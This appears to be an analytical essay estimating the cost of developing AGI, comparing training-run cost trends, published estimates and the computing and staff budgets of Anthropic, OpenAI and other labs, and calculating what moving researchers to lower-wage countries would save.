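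The anchors are harder to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. By November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If AGI required only tasks lasting a few seconds, it would have arrived already, so the short-task version of the brain anchor looks too low. But no one can tell whether 10³⁵ FLOP was a good guess until AGI is built. Crox's date of 2030 is based on corrected growth rates, but the target is as uncertain as it was originally.

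### What training runs have cost

Past spending is better documented. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of final training runs for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

The paper's preferred method counts the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the cost of electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones offer more computation for the same money. The paper assumes a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. If a chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, it would lose about $1.50 of value per hour at first. Multiplying the hourly loss by the number of chip-hours gives the hardware cost of the run.

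By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, a twentieth of the roughly $800 million it cost to buy the hardware. A company that already owns a data centre can budget for the $40 million, while a newcomer has to spend the $800 million on hardware or rent it.

Renting chips is simpler to price than owning them, but usually costs more. Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with public cloud prices and got costs about twice as high on average. Large developers avoid much of the difference by owning their chips or negotiating private deals.

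The cost of the largest final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud prices grew at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

The cost of the most expensive known runs has grown somewhat more slowly than that forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's database, adjusted for inflation. As of July 2026, that run had cost about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced an eighteenfold increase. However, the database includes only models whose costs Epoch could estimate, so it may be missing a more expensive run.

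Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives faster growth of 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold figure. The underlying estimates for individual models are rough, and Epoch considers the most reliable accurate to within a factor of three and the most speculative only to within a factor of thirty.

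#### Chips, staff and energy

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. These totals included the cost of experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers.

| Type of cost | Share of the total | Share if staff receive no shares |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
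| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Employees' shares in the company make a large difference to the staff cost. The paper put typical yearly compensation at $330,000 per person, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. It estimated the number of staff from the developers' published lists of contributors and, for most of the models, assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full working week on the project. Staff made up the largest share of the cost for Gemini Ultra, at 49%, but its 941 listed contributors may have made the staff estimate too high. Google also makes its own chips, which lowers the hardware cost and so raises the share spent on staff.

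Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff accounted for a similar share of the cost of both projects. Offshore labour could have saved a meaningful amount on models like these, but staff's share depends heavily on how much computing went into experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took, in total, 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final training run. Later evidence suggests this range was too low for a modern AI company.

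### Why AI gets cheaper while training gets more expensive

The price of using AI, by contrast, has fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, by 7- to 10-fold.

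Other studies give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed it to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. It also cites an earlier estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

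These falls apply to a fixed level of performance, so training costs can still rise. If algorithms need a third of the computation they needed a year earlier and chips offer 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, training a model as good as last year's would cost less than a quarter as much. The leading developers want better models, so they use five times as much computation as the year before and pay about 3.4 times as much.

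Roodman and Bye also measured what customers pay for answers, which is different from what it costs to develop a model. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidising part of the decline in prices. If so, prices could stop falling or rise when those investors want a profit.

The 13-fold rate applies only after somebody has reached a given score, so it can't be used to price the first AGI. It is more useful for the definition of AGI that requires a system to work as cheaply as a person. If a system's running cost started at ten times the cost of a person and fell 13-fold a year, the system would meet that definition after about eleven months. The developer might therefore pay for training, the expensive part, well before the system met the definition.

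### From one run to a research programme

An estimator can calculate the cost of a whole research programme by dividing the price of the final run by its share of the total. Denain and Wu found that this share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

The total for each Chinese company came from its IPO filings. MiniMax reported $141 million of research computing for the year to September 2025, and Z.ai reported $216 million for the year to June 2025. Neither company reported the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it by applying the formula above to the models each had released. They matched the spending to models that came out about three months later, since a company pays for the computing before the release.

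The margin of error comes from repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, the price of a chip-hour and any missing FLOP counts. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for all the models, on the grounds that these depend mostly on market conditions. An error in either therefore affects every model in the same direction and does not average out.

The margins of error are wide. For example, the final run for MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers its share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% is probably too low, because the total still includes research for the video models.

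The estimates have other limitations. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so counting its own machines would make the final runs' share smaller. The estimates also depend on how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu put at 5% to 20% in the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. OpenAI's share may have changed since 2024, as its computing spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

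If the same shares held for a larger project, one with a final run costing $1.6 billion would spend $7 billion to $17 billion on research computing. This range is a better guide to the cost of developing something new than the price of the final run alone. It still leaves out staff, and the shares come from companies that released several models over the period. A project with a single goal might need fewer experiments, or many more if its first approach failed.

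A larger computing bill also reduces the share of the budget that goes to staff. A project might spend 40% of its money on staff and 60% on computing, with computing costing twice as much as the final run in total. If computing instead cost ten times as much as the final run, the computing bill would be five times as large, and the staff share would fall to about 12%. Halving everyone's pay would then save about 6% of the total instead of 20%. Real projects with more experiments would probably need more researchers as well, so the staff share would fall by less.

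### Would better ideas make the computing unnecessary?

In *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (Domingos and Casado, 2024), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos predicted that "we do not need a trillion dollars to reach AGI at all". He said that spending that much on it would be a very bad investment, though he accepted that heavy spending would make sense if larger models led reliably to human-level intelligence.

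The case for scale rests on what has worked so far. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) argues that much of AI's recent progress came from building larger systems and training them on more data. For most of the field's history, many researchers had expected AI to need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. GPT-2, the best language model of 2019, learned from about 4 billion tokens and, by some accounts, could not reliably count to ten. GPT-4 learned from almost 13 trillion. Astral Codex Ten found that, as of 2026, no new kind of AI had overturned the established relationship between computation and performance.

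This record shows that scaling has been effective, but not that it is the cheapest route, because nobody knows what an undiscovered method would cost. Domingos may also be right about the trillion dollars even without a great breakthrough. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and chips kept offering 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the cost of a $1.6 trillion run would fall a thousandfold, to $1.6 billion, in less than five years, though a developer who wanted to be first might not be willing to wait.

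A single new idea could bring the saving sooner, but it would have to make the experiments cheaper as well as the final run. If OpenAI's final runs had cost nothing in 2024, its research computing bill would have fallen by only a tenth.

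## Comparing an estimate with what the large AI labs spend

Another way to check an estimate of AGI's cost is to compare it with the budgets of the companies trying to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so some estimates that once sounded absurd are now close to ordinary budgets. The comparison only works if the estimate and the budget cover the same expenses, and most of the well-known figures cover different ones.

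### Factories, data centres and rent

Several companies pay for the same computing at different stages. A manufacturer builds a factory and makes chips, a cloud company such as Microsoft installs them in a data centre, and an AI lab rents the data centre to develop models and serve customers. Each company tries to recover its costs from the next, so the lab's rent already covers a share of the factory, the chips and the electricity.

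A one-gigawatt data centre costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, including a fifth of the price of building it, and renting the same capacity costs more. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and press reports put its cloud bill for the year at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, which is only a guess, OpenAI paid nearly $13 billion per gigawatt. The cloud companies' profits and interest payments probably explain much of the difference between that figure and the owner's cost.

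The lab's own spending, minus what it spends on serving customers, is therefore the best figure to compare with an estimate of what AGI would cost to develop.

### The large estimates in date order

OpenAI's leaders came to see computing power as more important between 2016 and 2017. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters "play a less important role". OpenAI then began training software to play the video game *Dota 2*, and found that even a simplified version needed more than a thousand processor cores per experiment. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", in an email that OpenAI has since published.

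The $10 billion was a limit on the total cost of hardware, whereas OpenAI has said it concluded that year that it would need billions of dollars annually. Sutskever's immediate request was much smaller. He wanted 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year, and an increase in staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would be a 10,000-fold gain in four years. Epoch AI has found that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which amounts to about a fivefold gain in four years. A budget that assumed the 10,000-fold gain would therefore be too low by a factor of about 2,000, before accounting for better algorithms. Sutskever did not show how much his $10 billion estimate depended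 on this forecast. OpenAI spent more than $10 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

Reports in early 2024 of Altman's $7 trillion plan for chip factories did not specify a period for the spending. Spread over ten years, the plan would cost $700 billion a year, less than the roughly $1 trillion the industry now invests in AI each year. Much of today's money goes on finished chips and buildings rather than chip factories, but the size of the plan no longer makes it implausible.

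Altman's remark about burning $50 billion a year referred to losses, and OpenAI's losses have almost reached that rate. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $44 billion a year.

Aschenbrenner thought that a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. His trillion-dollar cluster was a projection of how much companies would spend, but it can be mistaken for his price for AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, for example, summarised the claim as AGI requiring data centres that cost "$100 billion or even $1 trillion". At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $1 trillion cluster would have a capacity of about 26 gigawatts and cost about $224 billion a year over five years, including running costs. A $100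 billion cluster would cost about $22 billion a year on the same basis.

He also expected the government to step in. In Part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project," he predicted that officials in Washington would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A commission that advises Congress had recommended one by the end of 2024, but private investors are still paying for the work.

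Berg and Ho worked out how much computing such a project could buy. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of national income at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme cost 0.8%, or $244 billion. They assumed three years of spending at the higher rate, with 80% of it going to hardware and chips improving by 30% a year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilisation would then use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

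The second calculation projected Nvidia's sales in the United States and assumed that one project took over most of the chips. This gave hardware costing about $230 billion a year, equal in computing power to 27 million H100s, and a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. Most of the money in the second calculation is not new spending, because companies were already on course to buy the chips and the government would mainly be bringing them together.

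Berg and Ho priced the power separately, estimating that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas plants to supply it would cost about $8 billion, or around 1% of three years' spending. The 7.4 gigawatts looks too low, because they appear to have assumed that chips running at 40% of their peak speed draw only 40% of their peak power. Chips also draw a good deal of power while waiting for data.

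Without that assumption the project would need about 18 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's later price of $38 billion per gigawatt, data centres of that size would cost about $700 billion, close to three years at $230 billion. The gas plants would still be only about 3% of the bill. Building them in time would be harder, because the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas capacity that Berg and Ho counted on for 2027 would cover less than half of the demand.

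Suleyman put the cost of staying among the leading developers at "hundreds of billions" of dollars over five to ten years, which is closer to a company's ordinary budget. If he meant $200 billion to $500 billion, the yearly cost would be $20 billion to $100 billion.

### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what a leading lab spends, because the company had to publish them before selling shares in November 2026. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth rate at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

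Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, the research firm Sacra's profile of the company, which takes the figure from the filing. Revenue was $16.956 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, so operating expenses were about $17.5 billion, 1.8 times the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the whole of 2025. Computing and infrastructure made up 56% of the third quarter's expenses. The other expenses included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations, which was unrelated to developing AI. Without that charge, computing's share rises to 64%.

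The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of what AI costs because about $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing.

The quarter was also unusually expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was 50% higher, for example, a company that had ordered all its computing years ahead would have paid about $8.2 billion for the same machines.

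Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving Claude's customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Computing for research and development therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, more than the estimated $4.1 billion for all of 2025.

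If the same split held in the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on research computing at a rate of more than $20 billion a year. But the split may have changed, and if all of the short-term computing went to customers, the research rate could have been as low as $10 billion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their computing, which would make such guesses unnecessary.

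Anthropic's $895.4 billion of future commitments is spread over almost two decades. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. About $378 billion more is due by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion is the closest figure to a budget for the coming year, and it is 77% above the annual rate of the third quarter.

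Other totals for Anthropic's commitments still circulate. In September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a figure of $517 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave that higher figure when the company first published its accounts on 26 October. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Writers can reach different totals by including different contracts, and the contracts were also growing. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week.

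### OpenAI's bill

Less is public about OpenAI's accounts, so the figures come from press reports, court testimony and the company's own statements. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including $5 billion on research, and about $16 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

The Next Web gives revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $21 billion. The true total may be higher, because companies usually leave some expenses out of adjusted figures. If a quarter of the year's $50 billion in computing spending fell in those three months, computing made up about 60% of the costs, close to Anthropic's share.

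Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the $50 billion is for research. Research accounted for nearly three-quarters of the company's computing bill in 2024, and the same share would be $37 billion in 2026. The 2026 share is probably lower, since OpenAI now has far more customers to serve.

OpenAI's long-term plans came to $750 billion in September 2026, according to Parekh. That is 15 years of spending at the 2026 rate, but the company wants to spend it faster. It internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an illustration. If OpenAI paid the same rent per gigawatt as in 2025, 12 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion a year, more than Berg and Ho's project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

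### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The largest budgets belong to the companies that own the data centres. For 2026, Amazon plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together they plan to spend up to about $740 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

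Most of this money does not pay for AGI research. Google has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents machines to outside customers and runs Google's own models for businesses. The rest is split between Google DeepMind (its main AI lab) and uses such as recommending videos. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's computing went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, though the company has since moved towards frontier AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also recover some of their spending by renting computing to OpenAI and Anthropic.

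Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. If DeepMind's computing cost as much per chip as OpenAI's, it would have spent $9 billion to $24 billion in 2025. Google designs its own chips, so it probably paid less. Even $24 billion is far below Alphabet's current annual capital spending.

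### The figures on the same footing

The table converts every figure to dollars a year. For the labs, it counts only computing, because that is the cost outsiders can most often separate from the rest.

| Estimate or budget | Dollars a year | Of which research | Basis of the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | $5 million | $5 million | Budget for 33 people, including staff |
| Sutskever, 2017 | Under $2 billion | Under $2 billion | Under $10 billion of hardware over five years |
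| Altman's chip factories, 2024 | Up to $700 billion | None directly | $7 trillion over an assumed ten years |
| Altman's remark, 2024 | Up to $50 billion | Unknown | Losses across the whole company |
| Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, 2024 | $224 billion | Unknown | Five years, with running costs |
| Berg and Ho, 2025 | $122–244 billion | All | Share of national income |
| Suleyman, 2025 | $20–100 billion | Unknown | $200–500 billion over five to ten years |
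| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | Computing bill |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | $37 billion at the 2024 split, probably less | Planned computing bill |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | Estimated computing bill |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $39.5 billion | Over $20 billion if the first-half split held | Third quarter multiplied by four |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | $9–24 billion | Unknown | Number of chips at OpenAI's cost |
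| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $740 billion | A minority | Capital expenditure, mostly for other uses |

Altman's $50 billion and the middle of Suleyman's range are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already spend. Both labs spend more in a year than Aschenbrenner's $100 billion cluster would cost, although they spread the money over many sites and use part of it to serve customers. Berg and Ho's project would cost three to six times as much per year as Anthropic's computing.

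Goertzel's estimate is far smaller. The third quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so Anthropic spent about $4.5 million an hour on computing. At that rate, his five-year American budget of $25 million would have lasted five hours and 36 minutes, and his cheapest foreign version, at $10 million, about two and a quarter hours. If only half of Anthropic's computing was for research, the American budget would have covered about eleven hours of that research computing.

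A trillion dollars would last Anthropic about 25 years at the same rate, but the rate is unlikely to stay the same. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, the company would spend $1 trillion in about two years and seven months. Its contracts point to slower growth, with $447.5 billion due before 2031, though it may well sign more.

Growth at the recent pace can't last long. AI investment of $1 trillion a year is already about 3% of US national income, almost four times the Apollo programme's peak share. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading labs are using most of the world's AI computing, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year. That would be affordable only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. An estimate that AGI would cost many trillions of dollars therefore needs an account of where the money would come from.

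### Do the budgets show what AGI needs?

Companies that want to build AGI spend tens of billions of dollars a year. This would show that AGI must cost at least that much only if the labs based their budgets on what AGI requires, and they have other reasons to spend.

Some evidence suggests that the labs spend so much because the research requires it. In 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with 55 employees and no large customer base, it decided that it would have to raise billions of dollars. Its researchers had seen their *Dota* program improve as they gave it more computing power. But rivalry was also part of the argument. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 graphics chips, compared with OpenAI's 600, and he wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

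METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this estimate understates the role of computing. Researchers who get more done with AI's help have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. When Tadepalli allowed for this, AI's share fell below 50%.

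He used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a lab quadruples its computing and keeps its labour the same, progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on this equation. If an equation like this is true, the labs' spending is producing real progress.

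The formula also shows why a yearly budget is a poor guide to the total cost. The formula's exponents add up to one, so a lab that halved both its labour and its computing would progress half as fast, take twice as long to reach the same point and spend the same amount in total. Falling chip prices would make the slower project cheaper. On this model, a lab that spends $40 billion a year rather than $20 billion is paying to finish sooner, and its budget is weak evidence of how far away AGI is.

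There is also good evidence that customers and competitors push spending up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. A company growing this fast needs more machines immediately and can afford to pay extra for them. Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as the labs competed for supply. A lab only following a long-term plan to build AGI would have had less reason to pay such prices.

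Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so it can't explain most of the company's bill. Competition may explain much of the rest. A lab needs a better model every few months to keep its customers, whether or not the model brings AGI closer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The same research could therefore be necessary both for AGI and for staying in business, and the two can't be separated in the accounts.

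Budgets also depend on how much investors will lend or invest. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue jumped. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. Funding on this scale indicates how much investors expect AI to earn, which could be a great deal even if AGI never arrives.

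In late 2024, while these plans were forming, Hyperdimensional questioned whether AGI would take data centres costing $100 billion or more, citing reports that the next large models had fallen short of the labs' own expectations. Fast progress since then weakens that argument, but it does not show that data centres of that size were necessary, because the labs also improved their algorithms and training methods.

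The industry's total spending overstates the cost of one successful attempt, because several labs are paying for similar research and training similar models. What a single lab has spent so far may be too low a figure, because no lab has built AGI yet. Suleyman's estimate of "hundreds of billions" avoids both problems because it covers only the cost of staying among the leading labs for five to ten years. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, computing alone would cost about $200 billion over five years or $395 billion over ten, so the estimate is sound. It would be the cost of AGI only if one of the leading labs built it within that time and nobody could have done it for less.

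## Repricing researchers and engineers at foreign wages

Moving a project abroad cuts the wage bill but not the price of chips, so the saving depends on the share of the budget that goes to staff. That share was 86% in Goertzel's 2010 plan and about 10% at Anthropic in late 2026.

### The savings formula

Suppose a project moves some of its jobs to a country with lower wages. If the new employees get less done, the project needs more of them for the same work. As a fraction of the project's total cost, it saves:

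Saving = staff share × fraction moved × (1 − wage ratio ÷ relative productivity)

The fraction moved is the share of the staff bill that comes from the jobs going abroad. The wage ratio is the loaded cost of an employee abroad divided by that of one at home. Relative productivity is the output of an employee abroad divided by that of one at home.

Suppose a $100 million project spends $40 million on staff and moves half of that work, $20 million worth, to a country where wages are a quarter as high. If the new staff are equally productive, they cost $5 million and the project saves 15%. If they are 80% as productive, the project needs five of them for every four people they replace, so they cost $6.25 million and the saving falls to just under 14%. If they are only a quarter as productive, the project saves nothing.

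Moving staff offshore can save no more than their share of the project's cost. Even if the whole team worked for nothing, this project would save at most 40%, assuming it still bought the same computing.

In most research, the maximum saving from lower wages is large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data that put labour at around 70% of research and development spending. The table applies the formula to that share and to three AI budgets, assuming equal productivity.

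| Budget | Staff share | Half the staff moved at quarter pay | All moved at quarter pay | All staff free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | 86% | 32% | 64% | 86% |
| Typical American research | 70% | 26% | 53% | 70% |
| Large AI models of 2020–2023, middle of Cottier and colleagues' range | 39% | 15% | 29% | 39% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 10% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

### What Goertzel's discount implies

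Goertzel expected a move to Brazil or China to cut his bill from $25 million to $13 million, a saving of 48%. If the whole saving came from staff, who account for 86% of the bill, staff costs would have to fall by an average of 56%. His $10 million version saves 60%, which would require a 70% cut in staff costs.

These are large cuts for a team of 33 that was to include about 17 experienced people. At the American rate of $130,000, those 17 would have cost $2.2 million a year. The $13 million version had only about $1.9 million a year for all staff, so the experienced people must have been cheaper abroad too. If they had accepted two-thirds of the American rate, about $430,000 would have remained for the other 16, or $27,000 each. That may have been realistic for local programmers in 2010. The $10 million version had $1.3 million a year for staff, which would not have covered the 17 experienced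 people even at two-thirds pay. That version could work only if many of them already lived abroad on local salaries.

Goertzel expected the move to reduce productivity modestly, but he kept the schedule at five years. If the team worked 10% more slowly, the $13 million version would cost $14.4 million and the saving would be 42%.

### Anthropic's staff bill

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). That is about $1.28 million a year each. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of the quarter (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026), but it was growing quickly, so its average headcount over the quarter was probably smaller and the actual cost per person somewhat higher.

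The total includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and share awards, according to DoNews (2026), which relays a Business Insider story. The share awards were the largest item, at $1.07 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Without them, an employee cost roughly $475,000 a year.

Operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so the staff share was 9.7%. If Anthropic had moved half of its staff cost to a country with a wage ratio of 0.25, and lost no productivity, it would have saved 3.6% of its expenses, or about $640 million. A 6.5% discount on computing would have saved the same amount.

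Share awards dilute existing owners but use no cash. Excluding those awards and the quarter's $1.96 billion charge for charitable donations, staff were only about 4% of expenses, and the same move would have saved 1.6%.

The saving depends even more on the quarter chosen. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff, or 19% of its expenses of about $17 billion, and the move would have cut total expenses by 7%. The quarterly staff bill then grew by less than a tenth, while all other expenses more than doubled. The third quarter was unusual because it included a donation charge and $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, but staff costs have also fallen relative to revenue over the long term. They were more than twice revenue in 2023, according to DoNews, and 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

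Anthropic's expenses also include serving customers, which is not part of developing AGI. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Even if every employee had worked in research, staff would have made up at most 32% of that spending, and the move would have saved at most 12% of it. The 12% limit is the fairest figure for a project set up solely to build AGI, although the true saving is lower because many employees work in sales, law and administration.

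Other labs can spend more on staff relative to computing. OpenAI told investors that its share awards had risen more than fivefold in one year to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. Judging by the revenue, that year was 2024, when OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing. Even without salaries, the awards equalled 65% of the computing bill, so cheaper staff could in principle have saved OpenAI much more than they would save Anthropic now. But most of that money went to people whom other labs were also trying to hire, who are the hardest to replace with cheaper staff.

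### Pay by country

A wage ratio of one quarter is realistic for ordinary programmers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American software developers at about $133,000 in May 2024, and that of computer research scientists at about $141,000. China's National Bureau of Statistics put average pay in software and information technology at about 239,000 yuan in 2024, or roughly $33,000. The comparison is rough because it sets the median for one occupation against the average for an industry. Programmers in Britain and Eastern Europe typically earn between the American and Chinese figures. India's big outsourcing companies have long paid new graduates around $4,000 a year, though experienced engineers there earn many times as much.

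These figures are salaries. A loaded cost also includes overheads, which can be nearly as high abroad as at home, so the wage ratio (foreign loaded cost divided by domestic) is usually higher than the ratio of salaries.

The leading labs pay far more. Anthropic offered staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Fortune (2026). They also receive shares. The highest offers go to a few researchers. Meta recruited one with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, but the researcher left after a year, according to Kabir.

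Pay for researchers like these varies less by country than pay for programmers. A company hiring a programmer in Bengaluru or Kraków competes mainly with other local employers, and many people can do the work. A researcher who has trained a frontier model has rare skills and can move to California or get an offer from a lab that will open an office nearby, so the employer has to match the international offer. Ethiopian programmers' pay rose for a similar reason once they could work directly for foreign clients. Their freelance rate of $25 an hour, earned over a full year, would exceed the Chinese average.

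Labs also have a good reason to pay top researchers so much. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill is about $7.4 million a year per employee. Replacing an average employee with one at a quarter of the cost would save about $960,000 a year, but the saving would disappear if the cheaper employee used the computing 13% less effectively. If only half of the computing is for research, the break-even figure is 26%. That is still a small difference between two researchers, since a good idea can make a training run several times cheaper and a mistake can waste the run.

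The locations of the labs' foreign offices fit this account. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the company began, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired researchers in Zurich, one of the most expensive cities in the world. These offices are near people the labs want to hire. When OpenAI announced an office in New Delhi in August 2025, and Anthropic one in Bengaluru two months later, each company described India as its second-largest market. Those offices were mainly for working with Indian customers, developers and officials. Google, however, has had AI researchers in Bengaluru for years. Low wages have not been the main reason labs chose where to do frontier research.

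### Could more researchers replace computing?

The savings formula assumes that a project needs as much computing abroad as at home. But researchers might save computing by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. If they can, lower-paid researchers could also reduce spending on computing, the largest item in a lab's budget, and the total saving could exceed staff's share of the budget.

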